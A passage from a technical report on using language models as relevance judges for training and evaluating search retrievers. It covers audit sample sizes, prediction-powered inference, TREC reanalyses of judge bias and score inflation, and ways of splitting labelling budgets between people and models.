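2. Draw labels at random from each group, taking a larger share of the rare groups.
3. Have people label the same items without seeing the judge's labels. Faggioli and colleagues warn that assessors may rely too much on a model's suggestions.
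4. Compare the errors in each group, counting grades that are too high separately from those that are too low.
5. Repeat the audit when the judge, its prompt, the queries or the system in training changes.

The invented example below shows why the groups matter. A judge has labelled 10,000 passages, and people check 200 from each of two groups.

| Judge's label | Passages | Checked | People agree | Estimated correct labels |
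|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1,000 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 700 |
| Irrelevant | 9,000 | 200 | 190 (95%) | 8,550 |

Weighted by group size, agreement is high, at 92.5%, but people would reject 300 of the passages the judge labeled relevant and accept 450 of those it labeled irrelevant. The judge therefore found only 700 of about 1,150 relevant passages. A simple random sample of 400 would have included only about 40 passages that the judge labeled relevant, too few to measure that group well.

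The most important groups for comparing systems are the systems themselves. If the judge overrates one system by 0.05 and another by 0.01, it adds 0.04 to the first system's lead.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* reports that, after an error in assigning work, assessors completed only 17,071 of 25,032 citation checks for a track on multilingual reports. The organisers used GPT-5 Mini for the rest. On 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81. The organisers also recalculated the results with every unchecked citation counted as supported, and again with every one counted as unsupported. When they ranked systems by citation support, the ranking with the model's labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 with the ranking that counted unchecked citations as unsupported, but only 0.48 with the one that counted them as supported. The ranking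 therefore depends heavily on whether the model was right to reject most of those citations.

### How many labels an audit needs

If the judge agrees with people on a share p of all items, the number of labels needed to estimate p to within a margin m at 95% confidence is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The developer doesn't know p in advance but can assume 0.5, which gives the largest n. With a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 385 labels. They would cost $3,850 at $10 each, less than 1% of Lambert's example of a smaller preference contract, or $139 at the crowd price of 36 cents. The audit needs the same number of labels whether the judge has produced a hundred thousand or a hundred million, so it becomes cheaper relative to the automated labelling as that labelling grows.

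This covers a single overall rate. Estimating agreement to within 5 percentage points for each of five query types takes 1,925 labels, or $19,250 at $10 each. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a judge that misinterprets a query will probably mislabel several of the passages for that query. If the sample has ten passages per query and the errors within a query have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs about 730 labels instead of 385. Checking one or two passages for each of many queries is better.

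Detecting a change in agreement takes more labels than measuring agreement once. If agreement falls from 80% to 75%, two audits of 385 labels each will show a statistically significant drop only about 40% of the time. Detecting the drop 80% of the time takes about 1,100 labels per audit.

### How Bing checks its labels

An audit depends on the people who supply the standard, because when a hired assessor and a model disagree, either could have misunderstood the searcher. Thomas and colleagues describe how Bing addresses this by collecting labels from the searchers themselves. Employees and contractors mark results as good, neutral or bad during their ordinary searches, and members of the public also send feedback. They all give feedback at or near the time of the search, with the full results page in view. Each entry in the collection records the query, a description of what the person wanted,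 and at least two results. The 2.5 million preference pairs came from about 50 countries and ten languages.

Bing can score any labeller, human or model, by how often it gives a higher grade to the result a searcher preferred than to one the searcher liked less. Bing used this standard to compare employees, crowd workers and GPT-4. Without it, Bing could have counted how often GPT-4 and the hired labellers disagreed, but not determined who was right.

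Once a model is in use as a judge, Bing monitors it in two ways. Every week, trained assessors relabel a stratified sample of its recent labels, and a metrics team investigates any shift in the rate or pattern of disagreement. Large shifts are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors. Bing also has the model repeatedly relabel a fixed set of queries. These labels should hardly change from day to day, so a sudden change points to a fault in the labelling system.

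The standard needs replacing over time. As the models improved, they got nearly all the easier pairs right, so Bing had to collect harder ones to tell good judges apart. Searchers can also be wrong, for example when an attractive caption or an unreliable page misleads them, so staff review the queries and results in the collection.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

An audit can also correct the score that the judge gives a search system. Suppose the judge grades a system's results for 5,000 queries and, on average, rates 70% of the top ten results as relevant. People then label the results for 100 of these queries, chosen at random. For this sample, the judge's average is 69% and the human average is 58%. The judge's average is 11 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 queries is 59%.

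This is prediction-powered inference. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, applied it to search. If $m_i$ is the system's score on query i under the model's labels and $h_i$ is its score under human labels, the estimate from N queries, of which people labelled n, is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)$$

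The first term is the judge's average and the second is the correction. The estimate is unbiased however lenient or strict the judge is, provided that the human-labelled queries are a random sample of the rest. Its 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{U} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the judge's error from query to query, and $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of its scores. In the example, suppose that both the human scores and the judge's scores vary between queries with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the judge's error with one of 15. The 100 human-labelled queries alone would give 58% with a margin of 6 points. The corrected estimate is 59% with a margin of 3, which would otherwise take about 370 human-labelled queries.

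The judge is useful when its error is consistent, even if its scores are wrong on average. If it always scores 11 points too high, the developer can subtract 11 points. If its error varied by 40 points between queries, the margin would be 8 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference by estimating how well BM25 ranks documents on two TREC collections, with labels from the open model Flan-UL2. The bootstrap, a standard method that uses only human labels, needed at least 40 labelled queries on the first collection before its 95% intervals contained the true score 95% of the time. On the second, 100 were not quite enough. Prediction-powered inference needed fewer than 20 queries on the first collection and fewer than 40 on the second. Its intervals were no narrower, so with this weak judge it improved reliability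 but not precision.

They developed a second method, based on conformal risk control, which raises and lowers the judge's predicted grades until the range contains the true score often enough on the human-labelled queries. This method needed slightly more labels, about 30 to 50, but gave narrower intervals. It can also give ranges for individual queries, which show where the judge is least certain.

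*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a recent test at Amazon that estimated the share of relevant products in the top four results of a shopping search. Its version of prediction-powered inference multiplies the LLM judge's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge does little harm. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50.

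That improvement is worth about 18 more human-labelled queries, or 74 labels. People could have supplied those for $27, at 36 cents each, while the model's labels cost $946. But Divekar also found that 3,000 model-labelled queries worked almost as well as 60,000, which would cut the model's cost to about $47. At that price, the method saves money if a human label costs more than about 64 cents. It is therefore much better suited to tasks that need expert labellers than to those crowd workers can do, at least with a judge of this quality.

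Divekar used 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, and 8,400 model labels to rank three versions of a live shopping search system. A test on real customers confirmed the order, and the best version raised daily sales by 4.07%. This is encouraging, but a random guess would rank three systems correctly one time in six.

The correction applies to averages, so it can fix a test score but not the individual labels that a retriever learns from. Each system, or each difference between two systems, also needs its own correction, because a judge may overrate one system more than another.

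### The reanalysis of TREC 2024

The judge's errors did differ between systems at TREC 2024. Upadhyay and colleagues had found a tau of 0.89 between the system rankings from UMBRELA's labels and from human labels. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, argue that this figure hides disagreement about the best systems. Some submitted systems were much worse than the rest, and any reasonable judge would rank them near the bottom, which raises tau.

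Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the top 20 systems by human labels, tau was only 0.51, meaning the two sets of labels ordered about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. The system ranked first under UMBRELA's labels was fifth under human labels, and the one ranked first under human labels was sixth under UMBRELA's.

One system ranked fifth under automatic scoring but fell to 28th when people did the scoring. Clarke's team had built it to exploit automatic scoring. It collected passages from 15 preliminary rankings, then used GPT-4o to grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. UMBRELA also used GPT-4o, though with a different prompt.

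Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every participant did something similar. They reordered the passages in each submitted ranking by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order among passages with the same grade. They scored the new rankings with both sets of labels. Scoring them with UMBRELA's labels is circular evaluation, because the same labels determine both the ranking and its score. The table shows Kendall's tau between the system orders produced by the two sets of labels.

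| Systems compared | As submitted | After reranking by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

After reranking, twelve systems had an almost perfect nDCG of above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels, but scored only between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

The inflated scores are the clearest result, and they follow almost automatically from the design. A system that sorts passages by UMBRELA's grades will score well when evaluated with those same grades, whether or not the grades are right, so its score no longer shows how much it could still improve.

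The low values of tau are harder to interpret. People had judged only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz give no error bars. The best systems are also close together, so two panels of human assessors might disagree about their order too, but the paper doesn't test this. The value for the top five comes from only ten pairs of systems, seven of them reversed. If the five systems were equally good and their order random, tau would be −0.40 or lower about a quarter of the time. Reranking also makes the systems more alike, which by itself makes them harder to rank.

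Among the top 20, reranking lowered tau only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement there existed before the simulation. Circularity made a larger difference across the top 60.

The same reranking also improved the systems under human labels. In the actual evaluation, Clarke's team had submitted another system that used a similar judge to rerank the organisers' baseline, which moved it from ninth place to fourth under human labels. A good judge is therefore useful in a search engine, but a developer who builds one in needs a different standard for testing the engine.

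### Whether people must remain the standard

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from TREC 2024 that UMBRELA's labels can replace manual ones for measuring how well whole systems perform. Thomas and colleagues report supporting evidence from Bing, where retraining parts of the ranker on a language model's labels, with everything else unchanged, produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step. Faggioli and colleagues, who set out both sides of the debate, add that a model doesn't get tired or bored, can work in many languages, and can judge far more documents than people could.

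The opposing argument is that a search engine exists to help people, so only people can say whether it has succeeded. Clarke and Dietz see a model that judges relevance as fundamentally the same as one that ranks by relevance, since both predict how useful a passage will be. On this view, a model whose judgments closely match people's is a strong ranking method, and comparing a search system with it shows only how similar the two are.

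Faggioli and colleagues considered two replies to this. The judge might be too expensive to use in a live search engine, or it might have information that the ranker lacks, such as a list of facts that a good answer should contain. They found neither fully convincing. An expensive judge can still rerank a short list, as Clarke and Dietz later showed, and if a model can collect the extra facts automatically, so can the search engine. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but developers can build the stronger model into their rankers too.

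The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bing chose its judge by how well it agreed with real searchers, so it also treats people as the standard. And even if only people can be the standard, hired assessors aren't necessarily better than a model, because they also have to guess what somebody else wanted. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a judge that agreed with people about past systems will also agree with them about new ones.

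The evidence favours using a model as the judge for a broad comparison of systems, provided none of them contains that model or a closely related one. The evidence is much weaker for choosing between the best few systems. A model's labels may also reveal fewer differences between systems than human labels do. When Faggioli and colleagues rescored the runs from TREC 2021, human labels showed a statistically significant difference in nDCG@10 for 74% of pairs of systems, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5's labels. GPT-3.5 is now old, but developers can easily repeat the test with a current model.

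### Judges that favour model-based rankers

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) shows how far a judge's errors can favour one kind of system. It compares rankings by language models with artificial rankings made from human labels. One artificial ranking puts BM25's top 100 passages in the best possible order according to those labels. Another uses the same order but swaps the first and last passages. The table shows nDCG@10 on the 2019 Deep Learning collection.

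| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Best order by human labels, with one swap | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Best order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Under the judge's labels, both language-model rankers beat the order that people considered best. Oosterhuis and colleagues had found the same with Flan-UL2 as both ranker and judge. Under Flan-UL2's own labels, its ranking had a DCG@10 (nDCG without the final division) of 23.7, compared with 17.4 for the best human-based order. Under human labels, Flan-UL2's ranking scored 12.8 and the human-based order scored 19.0.

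The comparison exaggerates the practical problem, because no real search engine has access to the human labels. Any judge that disagrees with the assessors will mark down a ranking built from the assessors' labels. In the table, the judge and the assessors put the three real systems in the same order.

A comparison of two real rankers on the 2020 collection is more worrying. Both compared passages in pairs, one using Flan-UL2 and the other Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under human labels, the Flan-UL2 ranker scored slightly higher (0.718 against 0.699), though the difference was not statistically significant. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the Gemini ranker scored significantly higher (0.933 against 0.917). This is consistent with a bias towards the judge's own model family, though one pair of systems can't establish it.

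Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge was biased towards text written by a model. When they had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, the judge's grades did not rise. The bias they did find was towards the order in which models rank passages.

They recommend using several judges from different model families, checking a representative sample with people, and using the judges to decide which versions of a system deserve human evaluation. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar web text may make many of the same ones.

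### Systems that know the criteria

A system can also earn high scores because its developers know how it will be scored. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 19 report requests from TREC 2024. For each request, assessors had listed 10 to 20 facts that a good report should contain. A language model checked which of these facts each report covered and whether the report's citations supported what it said. A system with access to both the facts and the model's instructions scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

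Dietz and colleagues don't regard these scores as real achievements. When they compared two reports on the same topic, they could not agree whether the one written with inside knowledge contained more relevant facts than the ordinary one, though one of them found its citations more trustworthy.

Their results at TREC 2025 suggest that knowing the judge's criteria can both improve a system and inflate its score. In the RAGTIME track, filtering sentences with the judge's own citation check raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. In the track's overview, eight of the team's short-report runs scored 0.92 to 0.96 automatically but only 0.52 to 0.64 under mostly human labels. Even so, the team had the four highest human-based scores for citation support in the multilingual task.

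Automatic scores were also too high for other teams, by varying amounts. The run with the best overall human-based score covered 23% of the required facts according to people and 50% according to the judge. Across all runs, the automatic and human-based rankings had a tau of 0.66 for citation support and 0.55 for fact coverage. Both are much lower than the 0.89 for passage grades at TREC 2024, so developers have more reason to pay for human checks of reports than of lists of passages.

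Rubrics can cause the same problem during training, so the final test needs new questions with rubrics the developer hasn't used in training. Dietz and colleagues recommend that organisers of public evaluations also run the systems on a platform where participants can't see the test material.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

An audit that compares only the labels can miss a model that correctly labels a document relevant but bases that label on an irrelevant paragraph. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested for this in *LLMs as Assessors*, using 120 queries and Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had, years earlier, highlighted every passage that answered the query. The researchers gave models the articles that people had found relevant, asked them to extract the useful text, and measured how much of it overlapped with the human highlights.

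On the 2009 queries, people had highlighted 58 to 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini extracted, depending on the examples in its prompt. The model found 67 to 81% of the text that people had highlighted. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B often extracted more than half of the article, and did so in 81% of cases with one set of examples. Both models did worse when the useful text was in several places, and Llama's precision tended to fall when only a small part of a long article was relevant.

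These figures don't show how often a model gives a correct label for the wrong reason, because the labels and extracts came from separate prompts. People also differ in how much text they highlight, and the study doesn't measure how well two people would agree. But the overlap is so low that a correct label is only weak evidence that the model found the answer.

The two models unexpectedly erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 90 to 94% of the relevant articles as relevant, but it also accepted about 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 17 to 19% of those irrelevant articles but rejected 36 to 43% of the relevant ones. Applying a correction for Llama's leniency to GPT-4o-mini's labels would therefore have made them worse.

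To catch reasoning errors, the developer can require the judge to quote the passage that justifies each positive label. Auditors first label the document and mark the useful text without seeing the quotation, then compare their marked text with it. This adds little work because they have to find the answer anyway. If the judge is just matching words, the comparison can reveal it before the queries change and the judge's labels start to go wrong.

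## Dividing the labelling between people and models

Auditing a judge for errors takes only a small part of a labelling budget. To spend the rest well, a developer needs to know how human errors differ from model errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences have a lot of noise (random errors that differ from label to label) but little bias (errors that lean the same way every time), while model preferences have little noise but more bias.

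*TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports that on 300 samples people agreed with one another almost 80% of the time and models more than 90%. But high agreement between models is not evidence that they are unbiased, because models with the same bias also agree.

### Why more labels cure noise but not bias

Suppose people's grades for a passage are right on average but have a random error with a standard deviation of one grade. A model's grades are 0.3 too high on average, and rewording the prompt changes them with a standard deviation of 0.5. If b is the bias and σ the standard deviation, the typical error of the average of n labels is

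$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

| Labels averaged | Typical error, people | Typical error, model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

One model label is more accurate than one human label, but with nine or more labels, people are more accurate. The model's error never falls below 0.3.

If a human label costs $1 and a model label costs 1 cent, human labels are the better choice only if the developer spends more than $11 on this passage, which few projects can afford. But a retriever learns a single way of scoring from all its training labels, so much of the noise averages out while the bias remains.

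Using several different models might seem to solve this, since each should have its own biases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had already labelled each pair. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel contains as much information as

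$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Three would be worth 1.7, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6.

The panel's majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The human labellers disagreed on many of the pairs, so some of these "errors" are defensible. But Kohli found almost the same effective number of votes on a task that compared chatbot answers. A second or third judge from another model family is probably worth paying for, but a ninth isn't.

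### Training a retriever on both kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues' study of MS MARCO, mentioned earlier for its sparse labels and its costs, gives the most direct evidence on combining human and model labels for retrieval. Their labelling model, Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters, worked through each training query in four steps:

1. It received a shuffled pool of about 31 passages, containing the one people had labelled and hard negatives from two retrievers.
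2. It picked out the relevant passages, reading up to 16 at a time. This left an average of 6.2.
3. It wrote a short answer to the query from those passages.
4. It selected the passages that would help produce a correct answer, which left 2.9. In a variant, it ranked the passages by usefulness and kept only the top tenth, usually a single passage.

Step 4, the last step, removes passages that are on topic but don't help answer the question. For "Why did Philippine stocks fall?", a history of the Manila stock exchange might pass step 2 but should fail step 4. Retrievers trained on the passages from step 2 had an MRR@10 of 0.335 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.353 for those trained on the passages selected in step 4.

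Some of the selected passages are still poor, so Zhang and colleagues changed the training loss. If $D_+$ is the set of passages the model selected and D also includes the negatives, the new loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{d \in D_+} e^{s(q,d)}}{\sum_{d \in D} e^{s(q,d)}}$$

Suppose a good passage accounts for 80% of the total in the denominator, a poor one that the model selected by mistake accounts for 10%, and the negatives share the rest. The loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1, so training changes little. If each selected passage had its own loss term instead, the terms would add up to about 2.5, almost all of it from the poor passage. Training would then sharply raise the poor passage's score and lower the good one's, because both are shares of the same total.

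The new loss does little to raise the score of a useful passage that the retriever scores low at first. It still did slightly better than the alternatives, with an MRR@10 of 0.353, compared with 0.340 for separate terms and 0.345 for picking one of the selected passages at random.

The table shows the results for each set of labels. The last column is the average over 14 collections that the retriever was not trained on.

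| Training labels | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | Other collections, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.386 | 0.431 |
| Model only, selected passages | 0.353 | 0.453 |
| Model only, top-ranked passages | 0.357 | 0.439 |
| Selected passages, then 20% of human labels | 0.382 | 0.447 |
| Top-ranked passages, then 20% of human labels | 0.383 | 0.445 |
| Selected passages, then all human labels | 0.393 | 0.442 |
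| Top-ranked passages, then all human labels | 0.392 | 0.443 |

On MS MARCO, combining the model's labels with a random fifth of the human labels closed almost all of the gap between model and human labels. Combining them with all the human labels worked better than using human labels alone, so the model's labels added information that the human labels lacked.

On the other 14 collections, the retriever trained only on the model's selections did best. It beat the one trained on human labels on 12 of them, by the widest margin on FEVER, where the task is to find evidence for claims (0.738 against 0.666). The retriever trained on human labels had an average barely above BM25's 0.429.

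One likely reason is that a retriever trained on MS MARCO's human labels learns some patterns specific to that dataset, such as preferring the one passage an assessor happened to mark. Those patterns raise its score on the MS MARCO test, whose labels come from the same process. On the queries that TREC assessors judged thoroughly in 2019 and 2020, the retriever trained on the model's selections scored almost the same as the one trained on human labels (0.680 against 0.682 in 2019, and 0.710 against 0.716 in 2020). These sets have only 43 and 54 queries, so they could miss a small difference, but they suggest that the gap of 0.033 on MS MARCO overstates the advantage of human labels.

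The model in the study also had some less obvious human help, because every pool contained a passage that people had already chosen. A developer starting without labels could not provide such a passage.

### Why two stages worked and mixing did not

The benefit of the human labels depended on the order of training. In the successful runs, the retriever trained first on the model's labels and then on the human labels. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the same 20% of human labels in with the model's, MRR@10 was 0.332, lower than with no human labels.

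They attribute this to interference between the two kinds of label. The model selected about three passages per query, while people usually marked one. The same passage can therefore be a right answer in one set and a hard negative in the other, so mixed training pushes its score both up and down. With two-stage training, the retriever first learns broadly from the more plentiful model labels, and the human labels then correct it without conflicting model labels. They compared only these two schedules, so a mix that gave the human labels more weight might also work.

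The second stage fits the retriever to the human labels. This improved the MS MARCO score but lowered the average on the other collections from 0.453 to 0.442. A developer should therefore collect the second-stage labels on queries that the search engine will receive.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost at $339 for the model's labels and $274,321 for the version with 20% human labels, assuming people judge all 31 passages for each query. Labelling a fifth of the queries would cost about $37,000 to $62,000 with the cheaper procedure that MS MARCO's assessors followed, at 38 to 63 cents per query.

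### Sending uncertain documents to people

Zhang and colleagues picked their human labels at random. Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, instead chose the documents on which a human label should remove the most errors. Their method, LARA, learns how to divide documents between people and a model during labelling.

For each document, the model (Llama-3.1-70B) gives a probability to every relevance grade. The margin is the difference between the two most probable grades:

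$$m = p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}}$$

A small margin means the model is uncertain, but its probabilities may be wrong. If people accept only half of the documents the model labels relevant with a probability of 0.9, those documents have an apparent margin of 0.8 but a true margin of zero, so people should check them.

LARA first asks people to label the documents with the smallest apparent margins. After each human label, it refits a logistic regression that predicts people's grades from the language model's probabilities, recalculates the margins and picks the next document. When the budget runs out, it uses the regression to correct the language model's labels for the remaining documents.

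Takehi and colleagues simulated this on four TREC collections that people had already judged in full. The table shows results for two of the collections, measured as Kendall's tau between each method's ranking of systems and the ranking from all the human labels. In the people-only method, assessors judged the top documents from each system until the budget ran out.

| Share judged by people | TREC-8, people only | TREC-8, LARA | TREC-COVID, people only | TREC-COVID, LARA |
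|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | – | 0.788 | – | 0.950 |
| 1/512 | 0.547 | 0.845 | 0.636 | 0.950 |
| 1/64 | 0.699 | 0.882 | 0.771 | 0.953 |
| 1/16 | 0.882 | 0.904 | 0.860 | 0.955 |
| 1/4 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.977 |

On TREC-8, the smallest budget, about 170 human labels, raised tau from 0.788 to 0.845. Without the regression, sending people the documents with the smallest apparent margins raised tau only to 0.789. At this scale, nearly all the benefit came from the regression's corrections to the other 86,000 or so labels.

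On TREC-COVID, which tests searches for medical papers, the model alone was so good that human labels made little difference until people had judged an eighth of the documents. The prompt could matter as much as the human labels. On TREC-8, a prompt based on Bing's gave a tau of 0.871 with no human labels, while LARA with the plain prompt needed about 680 labels to match it. But the plain prompt was better on TREC-7.

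The regression can only help if the model's probabilities distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. In Yu and colleagues' test on the 2019 Deep Learning collection, Gemma-3-4B's probabilities did not, averaging 0.987 for its correct "relevant" labels and 0.989 for its incorrect ones. With such a model, the developer could have people label the pairs whose verdict changes when the two items are swapped.

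### People for the top results, a model for the rest

A simpler rule is to have people judge the documents that matter most for the scores. In Otero and Parapar (2026), *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, people judge the top three documents from each system, and a model judges the rest of each top ten. The model's prompt includes either documents that people judged relevant to the same query or a narrative that another model wrote after reading them.

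Otero and Parapar compared this with having people judge a 10% sample of the whole pool, which takes similar effort. They measured how closely each set of labels reproduced the conclusions about which systems differ significantly that the full human labels gave, where 1 means the same conclusions and 0 means no better than chance. The model was Llama-3.1-8B.

| Labels | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
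|---|---|---|---|
| People only, top three | 0.732 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Top three, plus model with three examples | 0.924 | 0.878 | 0.705 |
| Top three, plus model with a narrative | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.785 |
| 10% sample, plus model with three examples | 0.772 | 0.607 | 0.572 |

Judging the top three was clearly the better use of people's time. Adding the model's labels then greatly improved the results on the two collections of short passages, but on TREC-8, which has long documents, it made them worse than using the human labels alone. A developer with long documents and a small model may do better to leave the rest of the pool unjudged.

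The narratives helped most on the long documents. With these narratives, the model's labels on TREC-8 had an F1 of 0.827, compared with 0.766 with the narratives written by TREC's assessors and 0.654 when the prompt contained all the relevant documents people had found. Keller and colleagues found that human-written narratives worked better, but their model saw at most two judged documents for each query.

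Extra human work does not always help, though, as Upadhyay and colleagues found when assessors edited or filtered UMBRELA's labels at TREC 2024.

### Targeting preferences the model probably got wrong

Lambert notes that sending a set of difficult preferences to people and most of the others to a model seems to work best on broad tests. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) developed reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, a way to find the difficult preferences. They tested it on conversations and summaries of Reddit posts, but not on retrieval.

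A model first labels every pair of outputs, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the reward model then gives a gap:

$$\Delta = r(\text{output labelled better}) - r(\text{output labelled worse})$$

Sorting the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest gives a curve that falls steeply, flattens out and falls steeply again. The first bend is the "elbow" and the second is the "knee". Above the elbow, the reward model's scores strongly agree with the label, so the label is probably right. Below the knee, they agree weakly or not at all.

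Pairs with the very lowest gaps don't need human labels. If the elbow is at a gap of 2, the method treats a gap below −2 as strong evidence that the label is backwards and reverses it. People start labelling at −2, the "reflection point", and work through the unclear pairs from there. The next reward model trains on their labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the model's labels from the safer part of the curve. The process then repeats.

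With GPT-4o as the first labeller, this raised agreement with human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6% on the conversations, with people labelling 6% of the data. On the summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people labelling 7%. Models trained on the resulting preferences beat the starting model 58.1% and 62.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for models trained entirely on human preferences. A model judged these comparisons and the paper gives no error bars, so it is safer to conclude that the targeted labels did about as well as the full set of human labels.

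Five rounds of human labelling alone left agreement on the conversations at only 75.8%. Adding the repetition and the filtering of doubtful model labels raised it to 87.7%.

This method and LARA are both poor at catching confident bias. If the first labeller always prefers longer summaries, the reward model learns that preference well and gives the pairs labelled that way large positive gaps. These pairs end up above the elbow, where Xu and colleagues have people check only a sample amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. A developer who directs human labelling at difficult cases therefore still needs to audit a random sample.

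### Choosing which outputs to compare

Developers can also save labels before anyone makes a judgment, by generating many outputs and choosing which to compare. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, generate up to 128 outputs for a prompt and select a few, normally two. For two outputs a and b, their rule picks the pair with the highest value of

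$$\bar{u}(a) + \bar{u}(b) - \lambda\, u(a,b)$$

where u is the similarity between two outputs, $\bar{u}$ is an output's average similarity to all the others, and λ sets the weight on diversity. The first two terms favour typical outputs, which tend to be good, and the last favours a pair that differ.

On general instructions, a model trained on the selected pairs beat the starting model 60.3% of the time, compared with 57 to 58% for random pairs. Setting λ to zero lowered the win rate to 55.3%, probably because a model learns little from two nearly identical outputs. Using the same number of labels to cover all 128 outputs for far fewer prompts gave 52.9%. An existing reward model supplied all the labels, so the study doesn't show how well the rule works with people. The study also didn't involve retrieval.

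Search developers have reason to be careful with the terms that favour typical outputs. If most of the generated summaries of a story amount to "Philippine stocks fall", that summary will get a high score under the rule, even though it fits the neighbouring stories equally well.

Selecting which items to label doesn't always help. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* tested four ways of choosing which TikTok comments to label, and none was consistently better than choosing at random. Buying more model labels worked better. With three of the four classifiers, training on 25,000 model labels gave better results than training on the full set of human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Detecting hate speech in a short comment is a different task from retrieval, but the result is a reason to try random selection first.

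### A plan for $50,000

Consider a developer who has $50,000 to train and test a retriever, with human judgments at $1 and model judgments at 1 cent. The money would buy 50,000 human labels or five million model labels. A reasonable division is:

| Purpose | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the judge and its prompt | 1,000 human | $1,000 |
| Two audits | 4,000 human | $4,000 |
| Training labels | 1,000,000 model | $10,000 |
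| Disputed cases | 35,000 human | $35,000 |

The first audit should come before the large purchase. The developer can have the judge label 20,000 passages for $200 and have people check 2,000 of them, which is enough to measure agreement separately for about five types of query. If the judge performs poorly, most of the budget is still unspent. The second audit checks the finished labels. Neither set of audit labels is used for training.

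A million model labels cover 20 passages for each of 50,000 queries. If the judge is right 85% of the time, 150,000 of those labels are wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025), which describes a method for dividing annotation between people and models, recommends that people label a share of the data equal to the model's error rate, plus a buffer. Even without the buffer, that would mean 150,000 human labels, three times the whole budget. To follow the rule, the developer would have to cut the model labels to about 280,000.

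Correcting individual labels is a poor use of the $35,000. If 40% of the disputed labels are wrong, people will fix 14,000 errors, which raises the accuracy of the full set from 85% to only 86.4%. The human labels are more useful in a second stage of training. If people judge the three most promising passages for each query, 35,000 labels cover about 11,700 queries, or 23% of the total, which is close to the share that worked for Zhang and colleagues.

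The developer can pick the queries on which the judge's best passages have the smallest corrected margins, or on which a first retriever disagrees with the judge. No one has tested that choice with two-stage training, and a retriever that ends its training on difficult queries might get worse at ordinary ones. Choosing perhaps a third of the queries at random would reduce this risk and also give the regression some ordinary cases.

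### Adapting the plan

The next table shows how the division changes in three other situations. The medical and legal version assumes each expert label costs $10, and the last column assumes a model that writes summaries and is trained for five rounds.

| Purpose | Standard | Medical or legal | New language | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
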